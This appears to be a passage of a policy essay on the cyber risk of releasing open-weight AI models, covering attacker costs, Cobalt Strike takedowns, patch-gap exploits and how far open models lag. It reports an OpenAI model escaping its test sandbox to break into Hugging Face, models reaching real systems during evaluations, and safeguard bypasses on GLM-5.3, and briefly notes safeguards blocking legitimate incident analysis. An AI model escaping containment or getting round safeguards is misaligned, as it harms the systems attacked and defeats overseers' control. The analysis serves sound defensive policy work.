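Zhuo and colleagues explain why this matters so much for neglected systems. Writing an exploit takes about as much work whether a program has fifty users or fifty million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. An old booking system used by one regional bus company might have many vulnerabilities, but finding them wasn't worth a week of a skilled person's time. If an agent can find them for a few hundred dollars, the company is no longer protected by being too small a target, a protection it probably didn't know it had.

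They also worry about follow-on attacks. Many larger organisations rely on small suppliers and barely maintained components, and an intruder who gets into one of these may be able to reach something more sensitive. A small target can therefore be worth much more to an attacker than the money it holds.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly argues that companies have long tolerated some internal weaknesses because nobody was likely to look for them, and that attackers can now search for them at scale. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from four leading developers reached real systems outside the tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

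These targets relied on the "attacker scarcity" that Irregular described. The people who defended Metasploit's release didn't have to count this scarcity as a safeguard, but it was one, and cheap agents remove it before any other.

### What the sum leaves out

An attacker has other costs, and some of them don't fall when the break-in gets cheaper.

Turning access into money is probably the most important. Somebody has to find a buyer for the data or negotiate a ransom, then collect the payment without revealing who they are. Suppose this takes $2,000 worth of human work per victim. The cost per success with GPT-6.2 Astra then rises from $3,360 to $5,360, and the $5,000 company is no longer worth attacking. The man in Addis Ababa may never have turned his break-ins into money. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to reduce this cost too, for instance by reading a victim's files and working out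 what would hurt most to lose. If they are right, the cost will protect small companies only for a while.

Attackers also have to rent servers, hide where their traffic comes from and pay for the model. A developer that hosts the model can close attackers' accounts, as Anthropic did in several of the cases above, which raises the cost of each attempt. Someone running a downloaded model avoids that added cost but has to buy or rent the hardware.

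Detection is harder to include in the formula, which treats each attempt as independent, but a hundred agents may share the same servers and techniques. If one company detects an attack, it can warn the others, which lowers the success rate of the entire campaign. Defenders stopped many worms this way. Warnings will work less well against agents that vary their approach, but their operators may still reuse the same servers.

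The risk of arrest grows with the number of victims. If we assume each attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading the police to the attacker, someone who carries out ten attacks runs a risk of about 1%, and someone who carries out a thousand runs a risk of about 63%. This should discourage large campaigns, but it does little to deter people who live where the police won't pursue them.

Rival attackers may also reduce the profits. The Russian-speaking operators had a script that removed other intruders' tools from the websites they had taken over. If many people run the same agents against the same weak companies, each can expect to make less. The companies may be no better off, because several intruders can do more damage than one.

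### More efficient, but perhaps not more effective

Lennart Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, doubts that any of this will change much in serious conflicts. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that automation makes offensive operations "more efficient, but not necessarily more effective". He thinks AI is bad at the creativity and deception that attackers need, but good at the fast, accurate detection that defenders need. An agent may also hit the wrong company or invent the data it was supposed to steal, and its operator might not notice for some time.

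His main example is an accident from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI model escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing it and broke into Hugging Face. It carried out 17,600 actions in four days. Hugging Face, using its own AI agents, noticed the break-in quickly because the model was trying so many things at once.

Other evidence supports him on stealth. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% for evading detection, up from 51% for its predecessor, even though the newer model improved sharply at finding and exploiting flaws. The NCSC says that current attack agents are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later ones may not be. Automation can also produce many exploits that don't work. After software makers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written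 them.

The claim about creativity has held up less well. In Zero Energy, the two Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research" against systems with no planted weakness. Maschmeyer could correctly reply that the models had no one to deceive, which leaves deception as the stronger half of his argument.

Speed weakens the argument from detection. Hugging Face caught an intruder that was active for days, and it had both the staff and the agents to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the range took less than 16 hours. If an alarm goes off on Friday evening at a firm with one part-time administrator, the attack may be over by Monday, leaving the alarm useful only for working out what happened.

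Maschmeyer's conclusion also depends on the attacker's goals. A spy agency that wants one document from one ministry gains little from an agent that fails noisily 95 times in 100, because the first failure may warn the target. A criminal who will take money from anyone can ignore those failures. Being more efficient also makes that criminal more effective, because the total take is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the average payment. Maschmeyer accepts part of this argument. He expects a period in which attackers exploit organisations that are slow to adopt AI, and he thinks small and medium-sized companies will be the most attractive targets.

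The Hugging Face incident also offers some support for open release. When the company tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to Chinese open-weight models. Vetted access for incident responders might have solved this problem, but only if somebody had arranged it beforehand.

Before a release, a developer could replace the table's assumed success rates with measured ones by running the model against a cyber range with a working security team and recording how often the model succeeds, how often the team notices and how quickly. The cost estimates are already fairly good, but costs are falling fast enough that a success rate that looks reassuring for one model may not be reassuring for the next.

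## Ask what repair is available after release

The argument from precedent depends on defenders being able to repair the weaknesses a released tool reveals. People usually have a patch in mind, but network defenders have also relied on two other remedies. They can recognise an attack tool and block it wherever it appears, or the tool's maker can restrict or withdraw it. All three remedies work differently against a model whose weights are public.

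A patch stops an exploit written by a model just as well as one from a tool, because it removes the flaw that both need. Against a tool that doesn't change, the patch is usually enough. Once a company has patched the flaw behind a Metasploit module, the module no longer works there, however many people have a copy, and somebody has to write a new module for a different flaw. But someone with a capable model can have it start looking for a different flaw the same day.

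### How defenders contained Cobalt Strike

Patching does little against Cobalt Strike because intruders use it after they have gained access, often through a deceptive email. Defenders therefore had to target the program itself.

In November 2022 Google published 165 detection rules for Cobalt Strike's components. Security Affairs reports that Google had found 34 cracked release versions in circulation, containing 275 different program files. Dark Reading's *Google releases YARA rules to disrupt Cobalt Strike abuse* explains that pirated copies usually can't update, so Google flagged every version older than the current one. Paying customers could avoid being flagged by staying up to date.

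This works because the code is stable. Gangs share the same files, so a rule written after one break-in also detects the program at other companies. An attacker can alter the files, but that takes skill, and Google's rules covered many components, so a change to one may leave others recognisable. Switching to another program is simpler. According to Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*, some attackers had already moved to similar programs such as Brute Ratel and DeimosC2.

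The attempt to take Cobalt Strike away from criminals began in 2023. Microsoft estimated that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. That March, a federal court in New York gave Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for healthcare organisations, permission to act against the servers behind the attacks. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that they could notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take the servers offline. Cobalt Strike's agent, Beacon, receives its commands from such a server, so taking the server offline cuts the intruder off from the victim's machines.

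In *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), Microsoft called its operation against criminal use of Cobalt Strike broader and more complex than its earlier ones, which had disrupted the control servers of particular malware families. A Microsoft official predicted in TechTarget's *Microsoft Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023) that criminals would move to new hosts, so the company planned to seek a permanent injunction and continue the operation.

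Police joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency and coordinated internationally by Europol. In July 2024 police flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. In 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains, and on average they took servers down less than a week after detecting them in the United States and less than two weeks after worldwide.

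The 80% fall is in sightings of one product, as counted by the company that sells it. The count would also fall if criminals switched to Brute Ratel or got better at hiding their servers, even if they attacked just as often. The campaign's reach also had legal limits. A Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction".

The conditions for containment were also nearly ideal. Cobalt Strike's owner wanted to stop the abuse and had clear legal rights over the copies, and the code barely changed from one victim to the next. Even so, containment took years of work by companies and the police of seven countries, and still left a fifth of the copies in use.

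### What a defender can still recognise

An attacker who downloads a model runs it on their own or rented machines. No equivalent of Beacon has to reach the victim, so the victim's security software can't look for the model's file. It can examine only the commands and programs the model has produced, and the model can write new ones for each target. A signature based on one break-in may therefore fail at the next company.

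Attacks by AI agents still leave some traces that defenders can recognise. Many agents use existing tools, and if an agent installs Beacon on a server, Google's rules will still detect it. The control servers behind an attack can also still be seized. For code that a model has just written, defenders have to look for suspicious behaviour, such as an employee's account suddenly opening files the employee has never needed.

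AISI could see how well that works when it set models to attack a copy of its own research platform, which had the same defences as the real one. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic. This was only one platform, but if the pattern is general, recognising an AI-run attack depends on good monitoring, which a hospital with one administrator probably lacks. Google's rules, by contrast, were free, and almost any security product could use them.

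### Copies nobody can recall

A company that hosts a model can repair it by retraining it or adding a filter, and every user then gets the corrected version. Hosted models do fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get round all the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

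Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer repair their copies. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the most relevant example. When Z.ai announced the model in August 2026, it limited access to selected security partners through a tiered programme, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That restriction stopped mattering once the weights were public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and say the model can also help defenders. Z.ai could release a better protected version, but anyone who preferred the original could keep using it.

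Fortra's methods depended on conditions that published weights don't meet. It could go to court because criminals had no right to their copies, whereas a developer who publishes weights has normally given everyone permission to use them. Fortra and the police could also cut Beacon off from its server, but a downloaded model doesn't need to contact a server.

Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike become less effective over time because they miss updates and defenders learn to recognise them. A released model's weights work as well years later as on the first day. The model becomes less dangerous only as defenders fix the flaws it can find, and other people can train it further in the meantime.

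Companies that run open-weight models for users could still restrict access after release by watching for misuse and closing accounts. Many users pay for this service because large models need expensive hardware. The restriction would stop only attackers without their own hardware, though these may include most beginners, and it stopped nothing in the one experiment described below that tested it.

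### Six Firefox exploits from published fixes

Firefox is open source, so when Mozilla fixes a flaw in it, the change usually appears in public code before users get the new version. A skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the change. Attackers have long known about this delay, called the patch gap, but exploiting it took time and expertise that few of them had.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could supply that expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. The model worked offline and used only information that was public when each version came out. Each exploit let an attacker take files, including saved passwords, from anyone who opened a web page. The researchers allowed up to 48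 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

The whole experiment cost much more. Epoch spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. A beginner with $1,000 therefore could not have repeated it from scratch, but someone who already had the setup could have attacked the next version for about that much.

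The published fixes weren't enough by themselves either, because every attack on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers later reported to Mozilla. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch also spent around $100,000 on those. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

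Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the Firefox exploit is only one step in an attack, because someone who wanted to use it would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it. He is right, and this limits what anyone can infer about actual harm. But criminals already know how to set up a website cheaply, whereas writing a browser exploit used to require a specialist.

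None of the providers' safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the researchers. They had described the work as a security exercise, but they say a real attacker's requests would have looked the same apart from that.

### When publishing a patch helps attackers

Epoch's result complicates the usual disclosure advice. Cyentia recommended that researchers leave more time between releasing a patch and publishing the exploit code, so that users could update first. Holding back the code helps less if an attacker can use a model to produce an exploit from the patch within two days.

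Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one release and an attacker has an exploit two days later, users remain exposed for at least five more days, and longer if they put off the update. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that patch gaps also exist in phone operating systems and the built-in software of routers. Router owners may take years to install an update.

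AI models can turn patches into working exploits even when the software's source code is secret. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and each of those gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on closed-source software, but they expect the threat to grow.

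One proposal is for software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, move them from test versions to the main release faster, and avoid publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine those flaws. These measures have a drawback for open-source projects, where public review helps catch bad fixes. Maintainers may have to let fewer reviewers see a change in order to hide it from attackers.

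Fixing flaws is still better than leaving them unfixed, because without a patch everyone stays exposed for as long as the flaw exists, while the patch gap exposes only those who haven't updated yet.

### What "no patch neutralises a model" means

After a hacking-capable model is released, defenders can still fix every individual flaw it finds. But they can't apply one fix that removes its ability to find the next flaw, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. People who oppose releasing such a model sometimes say that no patch can neutralise it, which is true in this narrow sense.

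A single patch can still stop many attacks. All the attacks on recent Firefox versions relied on the same unpublished flaw, so Mozilla's October 27 fix probably broke them all. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder. Someone with GLM 5.3 would now have to find another flaw, which may take a long time or be impossible with that model.

A model may soon run out of serious flaws to find in a small, carefully maintained program. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Mythos reported five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in Firefox 150, a much larger program, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos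 Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

In some programs, though probably not all, continual patching can remove the flaws that a particular model is able to find. Whether it does depends on how many of these flaws there are and how quickly people can fix them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best reply to worries about repair is that a model that finds a flaw can also draft a fix, test it and check that it hasn't broken anything else. This works particularly well when the people running the model also control the software.

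Over two weeks, for example, AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in the configuration of AISI's own platform. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it, and finding it cost less than £150. Model time for the whole project cost less than £1,000. The staff fixed the problems they confirmed without having to persuade a supplier or wait for millions of users to install anything.

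Staff time was the larger cost. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to start with, but it took the most human time because it produced so many exaggerated or irrelevant warnings. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could reliably tell which findings mattered.

Large software companies report similar gains. According to Anthropic, about 50 partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Business customers used another Anthropic product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

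Progress has been much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic has to report its findings to maintainers who are often volunteers. The table compares the company's counts in May and November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May figures from the dashboard, and the November figures come from the updated version (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
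|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if no more were reported.

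That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes details, and many of the reports were less than 90 days old. The estimate also misses some fixes that maintainers ship without an announcement. But the backlog of reports doesn't include flaws that are still waiting for review. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

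Some outsiders distrust these numbers. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected to the May report because almost none of the flaws had patches and the company wouldn't release details. In September, Garrity of VulnCheck found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while its detailed ledger listed only 202. He also found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

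This seems to conflict with the 89% agreement Anthropic reported in April, but those reviewers were experts judging a sample of reports, whereas maintainers know how people use their software. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but they also have to spend time finding the half of the supposedly serious reports that deserve attention.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits try to address this through Patch the Planet, a program that supplies people as well as models. OpenAI accepts in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that "discovery alone does not protect users", and says that security engineers review the findings and help fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, and 51 issues and 64 pull requests across 19 projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a maintainer still has to accept, so these numbers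 show how fast the team could write fixes, but not how fast the fixes reached users. Trail of Bits has since published software that lets agents develop patches and check that the patches don't reintroduce old faults.

### The slow step

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that finding flaws is no longer what holds defenders back, at least where they have access to a strong model. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report.

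Anthropic's own figures suggest another delay after the report goes out. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, more than two thirds of the total, but had patched only 629. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The company said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but most of the flaws it had reported were still unpatched, so that average presumably covers only those that maintainers fixed quickly.

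Users must then install the fix, and none of these programmes' counts cover that step. Anthropic records a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and notes that the fix may not be widely installed. The best figures on installation are still Cyentia's older ones. Half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft software were fixed in about 22 days, while some other makers' products took more than two years to reach the same point. If those times still hold, an attacker who can turn a fix into an exploit in two days has nearly three weeks to use it before half of the flaws in even Google and Microsoft software are fixed.

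So the slowest step depends on the software. For a browser that updates itself, it may be the wait for the next release, and for a volunteer project it is reviewing reports and writing fixes. In a hospital that can't switch off its equipment for updates, installation is likely to take longest.

Lambert is fairly optimistic. He expects an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software, but thinks they are good at muddling through. He takes reports of overstretched security responders as a sign that the system is working, though the reports also suggest that the work depends on a limited number of people.

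An attacker only needs to find one flaw and exploit it, and a model with public weights speeds up both steps. Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it, fix it, ship the fix and get people to install it. The model would help them most with finding flaws, which is already the easy part, and somewhat with writing fixes. It wouldn't give an overworked maintainer an experienced colleague to check the fixes, as Patch the Planet does, or give a hospital a quiet night to restart its machines.

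## Test the claim that attackers already have it

Slow repairs are a reason to withhold a model only if attackers lack something equally good. Shevlane and Dafoe call this issue counterfactual possession. In 2024 Rohlf thought people should assume that bad actors already had similar tools, and some people now say the same about much stronger models.

Nobody can judge the claim without knowing which attackers have the capability, whether their version is as good as the one awaiting release, and whether they have it today or will get it later. The cost and reliability of their version also matter.

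### States, criminals and everyone else

In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that many people believe the US National Security Agency had developed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, recalls that attackers later used some of the leaked code in WannaCry, and that NotPetya also relied on an exploit linked to the agency. Both were among the most damaging attacks in recent history. A government already had these tools before the leak, but publishing them still did great harm because it gave them to people who didn't have them.

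"States have it" is therefore a weak argument for publishing a model's weights, but a good one for quickly giving a strong model to the organisations that states are most likely to attack. A developer can do this through vetted access.

The claim that criminals already have the capability is a stronger argument for publication. If gangs already run an equally capable model on their own machines, publishing another one mainly helps defenders who had none. But many of the criminals in the cases above used hosted models, and the developer can cut off their access. A published model would be more useful to them because they could keep a copy permanently.

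The claim that "everyone will have it in six months" mostly supports waiting, because defenders can spend those months fixing flaws. It supports immediate release only if defenders who lack access would gain more from having the weights early than attackers would.

There is little direct evidence of what attackers run in private. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That doesn't show whether the attackers had their own model, since open-source agent software can also use a hosted one.

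### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers with enough hardware can get at least the capabilities of the best open-weight model. Several testers have estimated how many months that model is behind the best closed models.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications. The easiest 18 required a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight required at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. AISI then looked for an older closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two models' release dates.

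By this method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was four months behind, because it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Together, the tests showed a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

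Epoch AI published its own estimate of the lag, six to seven months, on October 16. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index of cybersecurity ability. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored highest among the open-weight models.

In December AISI found that an open-weight model had caught up with the closed frontier of June. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with an Anthropic model on three new ranges. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

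| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software on every machine; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: a better protected version; the model starts outside and has to get in through a vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, but similar average progress |
| Zero Energy: the hard range that GPT-6 Astra solved | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

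The results show that a downloadable model can sometimes take over a network with basic protections. There were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better or to rule out that it is somewhat worse. Kimi came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag was still within AISI's July range.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference may come from the date to which each lag is measured. AISI compares release dates, while Mantell and Stewart, summarizing Epoch's result in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, say that today's best open-weight model matches the top closed models of six to seven months ago. If "today" means mid-October, GLM-5.3 matched the top closed models of March or April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so AISI's method would put it only four or five months behind.

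The release date can also be ambiguous. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and published the weights in November. An attacker who wanted a private copy had to wait a few weeks longer than AISI's figure suggests.

How far open models lag also depends on which skills are compared. They tend to lag less in general ability than in hacking. In 2026, up to the spring, they trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general benchmarks. But on some security tests, open models don't lag. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

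The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why open models might lag in hacking. Developers can improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would collect few examples of such help. If this is right, restricting a hosted model's hacking abilities also slows competitors who might otherwise copy them into an open model. But the effect may not last, because Chinese developers have started to train their open models specifically for security work.

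### A short lag can hide a large difference

A lag in months doesn't show how much weaker the open model is. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved writing exploits for part of Chrome, the best American models gained full control of what the program ran in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

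CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with the four-month lag AISI found, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out during those four months and were among the largest jumps in capability AISI had ever measured. An attacker with GLM-5.2 had roughly the capabilities of February's best closed models, which were much weaker than June's.

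Other results make it unlikely that open models will stay at that level. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3, an open model, also solved some.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks, but AISI's December tests didn't cover writing exploits, which had been a clear weakness of Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights. If that worked, the model may be good at moving through a network with known weaknesses but still poor at exploiting novel flaws. The cut evidently left a lot of ability in place, and the model refused none of AISI's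 tasks.

### Cheaper, but less reliable

Open models are usually cheaper to run. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI calculates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI also compared the cost of short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times V4-Pro's 28 cents. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out every task that the open model sometimes failed. Attackers care about those tasks too, and they have to pay for the failed attempts.

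Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs, for example, cost about $42 each, according to Faisal. If the failed runs cost the same, a takeover cost an average of $140 on the easier Doing Life network and $420 on the harder one. Failed runs may well cost more, since a model that gets stuck can keep going until it uses up its budget. Even so, these are small amounts for a criminal who expects to make thousands from a victim.

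The prices are for a model that somebody else hosts. Beginners who can't afford the hardware may therefore have access to Kimi K3.1 Pro only through a company that could close their accounts.

### What AISLE showed its models

The most influential evidence that attackers already had something like Mythos came from the security company AISLE, which reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with smaller models in April 2026. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had used to take full control of a machine. One of the eight used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another small open model worked out the core of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

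But AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant code. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models got a description of the vulnerability to look for and some hints. Mythos Preview had started with an entire program and a general request.

Recognising a flaw in selected code is much easier than finding it unaided, mainly because of false alarms. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted AISLE's results. The models reported a flaw in all 18 cases where there was one, but also in 12 of 18 cases where there wasn't. Suppose a program is split into 1,000 sections, one of which contains a serious flaw. At those rates, a model would flag that section and about 666 others, and someone would have to check them all to find the real flaw. Eighteen cases are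 too few for a precise rate, but even a much lower rate would produce many false reports.

Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan made a similar point to Nolan. He thought the hard part was finding weak points in millions of lines of code and confirming that they could be exploited, and Mythos Preview had done both by itself.

AISLE answered part of this objection with nano-analyzer, a program that sends a whole codebase through a small model. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without anyone selecting the code first. This is better evidence, though AISLE still knew which report to look for. Nano-analyzer also found new bugs that AISLE didn't know about beforehand, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them.

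An outsider then tried nano-analyzer with two open-weight models on about 50 files from the affected part of FreeBSD. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reports that both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion. Defenders and attackers can both afford to run such a search many times, but someone who doesn't already know about the flaw can't easily tell when to stop.

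Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts three publicly listed FreeBSD flaws found by AISLE's staff with their own methods and three found by Anthropic in the same release cycle. Fort works for AISLE and chose the comparison, but the public record is easy to check. The count suggests that in April experts could already get some of Mythos Preview's results with weaker models and good software of their own.

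Most attackers aren't in that position. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that smaller models need more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools to match Mythos. AISLE's staff did expert work that Anthropic's model had done itself. AISLE has since published nano-analyzer, so some of that work is now freely available too.

### Small increases that add up

If experts could already do much of what a stronger model can do, releasing it adds less risk than its abilities alone suggest. This addition is usually called marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the term for the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and older technology. They ask assessors to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence of what the open model changes. Assessors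 should also state any assumptions and consider how easily people could defend themselves. Kapoor and colleagues examined several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and found too little research to establish the marginal risk.

The method avoids the common mistake of blaming a model for everything an attacker does with it. If a model only repeats exploits that anyone can find with a search engine, as Rohlf thought GPT-4 did, withholding it prevents very little.

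Critics object that small increments can add up to a large one, as they did with open-weight models in 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, on average reached step 11 of The Last Ones, a third of the way through an attack on an easy network. A month later, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which sometimes takes over a better protected network. Each developer could have pointed to the previous model and called its own contribution modest, but the combined gain over those five months was large.

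Marginal risk is still a valid measure for a single decision. If Moonshot had withheld its model, attackers would still have had GLM-5.3, so Moonshot is responsible only for the risk its model added. But someone has to track the total added risk across releases, and a developer who compares each release only with the last one won't. A simple precaution is to also compare every new model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026, and decide in advance how much total change would be too much.

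### What a delay is worth

AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the months when defenders can use a strong closed model before anyone can download an equally strong one. How much that time helps depends on how quickly people fix what the model finds.

Suppose a new model finds 1,000 flaws on its first day and only defenders have access to it. Each month they fix a constant share of the remaining flaws. The table shows how many are still open when an equally good open-weight model appears.

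| Share fixed each month | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 885 | 833 | 808 |
| 10% | 656 | 531 | 478 |
| 25% | 316 | 178 | 133 |

If the developer publishes the weights immediately, attackers start with all 1,000 vulnerabilities. A six-month delay leaves them 531 if defenders fix 10% a month and 178 if they fix 25%. Open-source maintainers worked through Anthropic's reports between May and November at roughly the pace in the 3% row, and at that pace a six-month delay achieves very little.

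Defenders could fix flaws at the same rate after an immediate release, so 531 might be left after six months either way. The delay matters because attackers can't use the model to find the flaws that are fixed before its release. One way to measure this is to add up the open flaws in every month that attackers have the model. If defenders fix 10% of the open flaws each month, the total is 10,000 with an immediate release and about 5,300 with a six-month delay. If they fix 25%, the totals are 4,000 and about 700.

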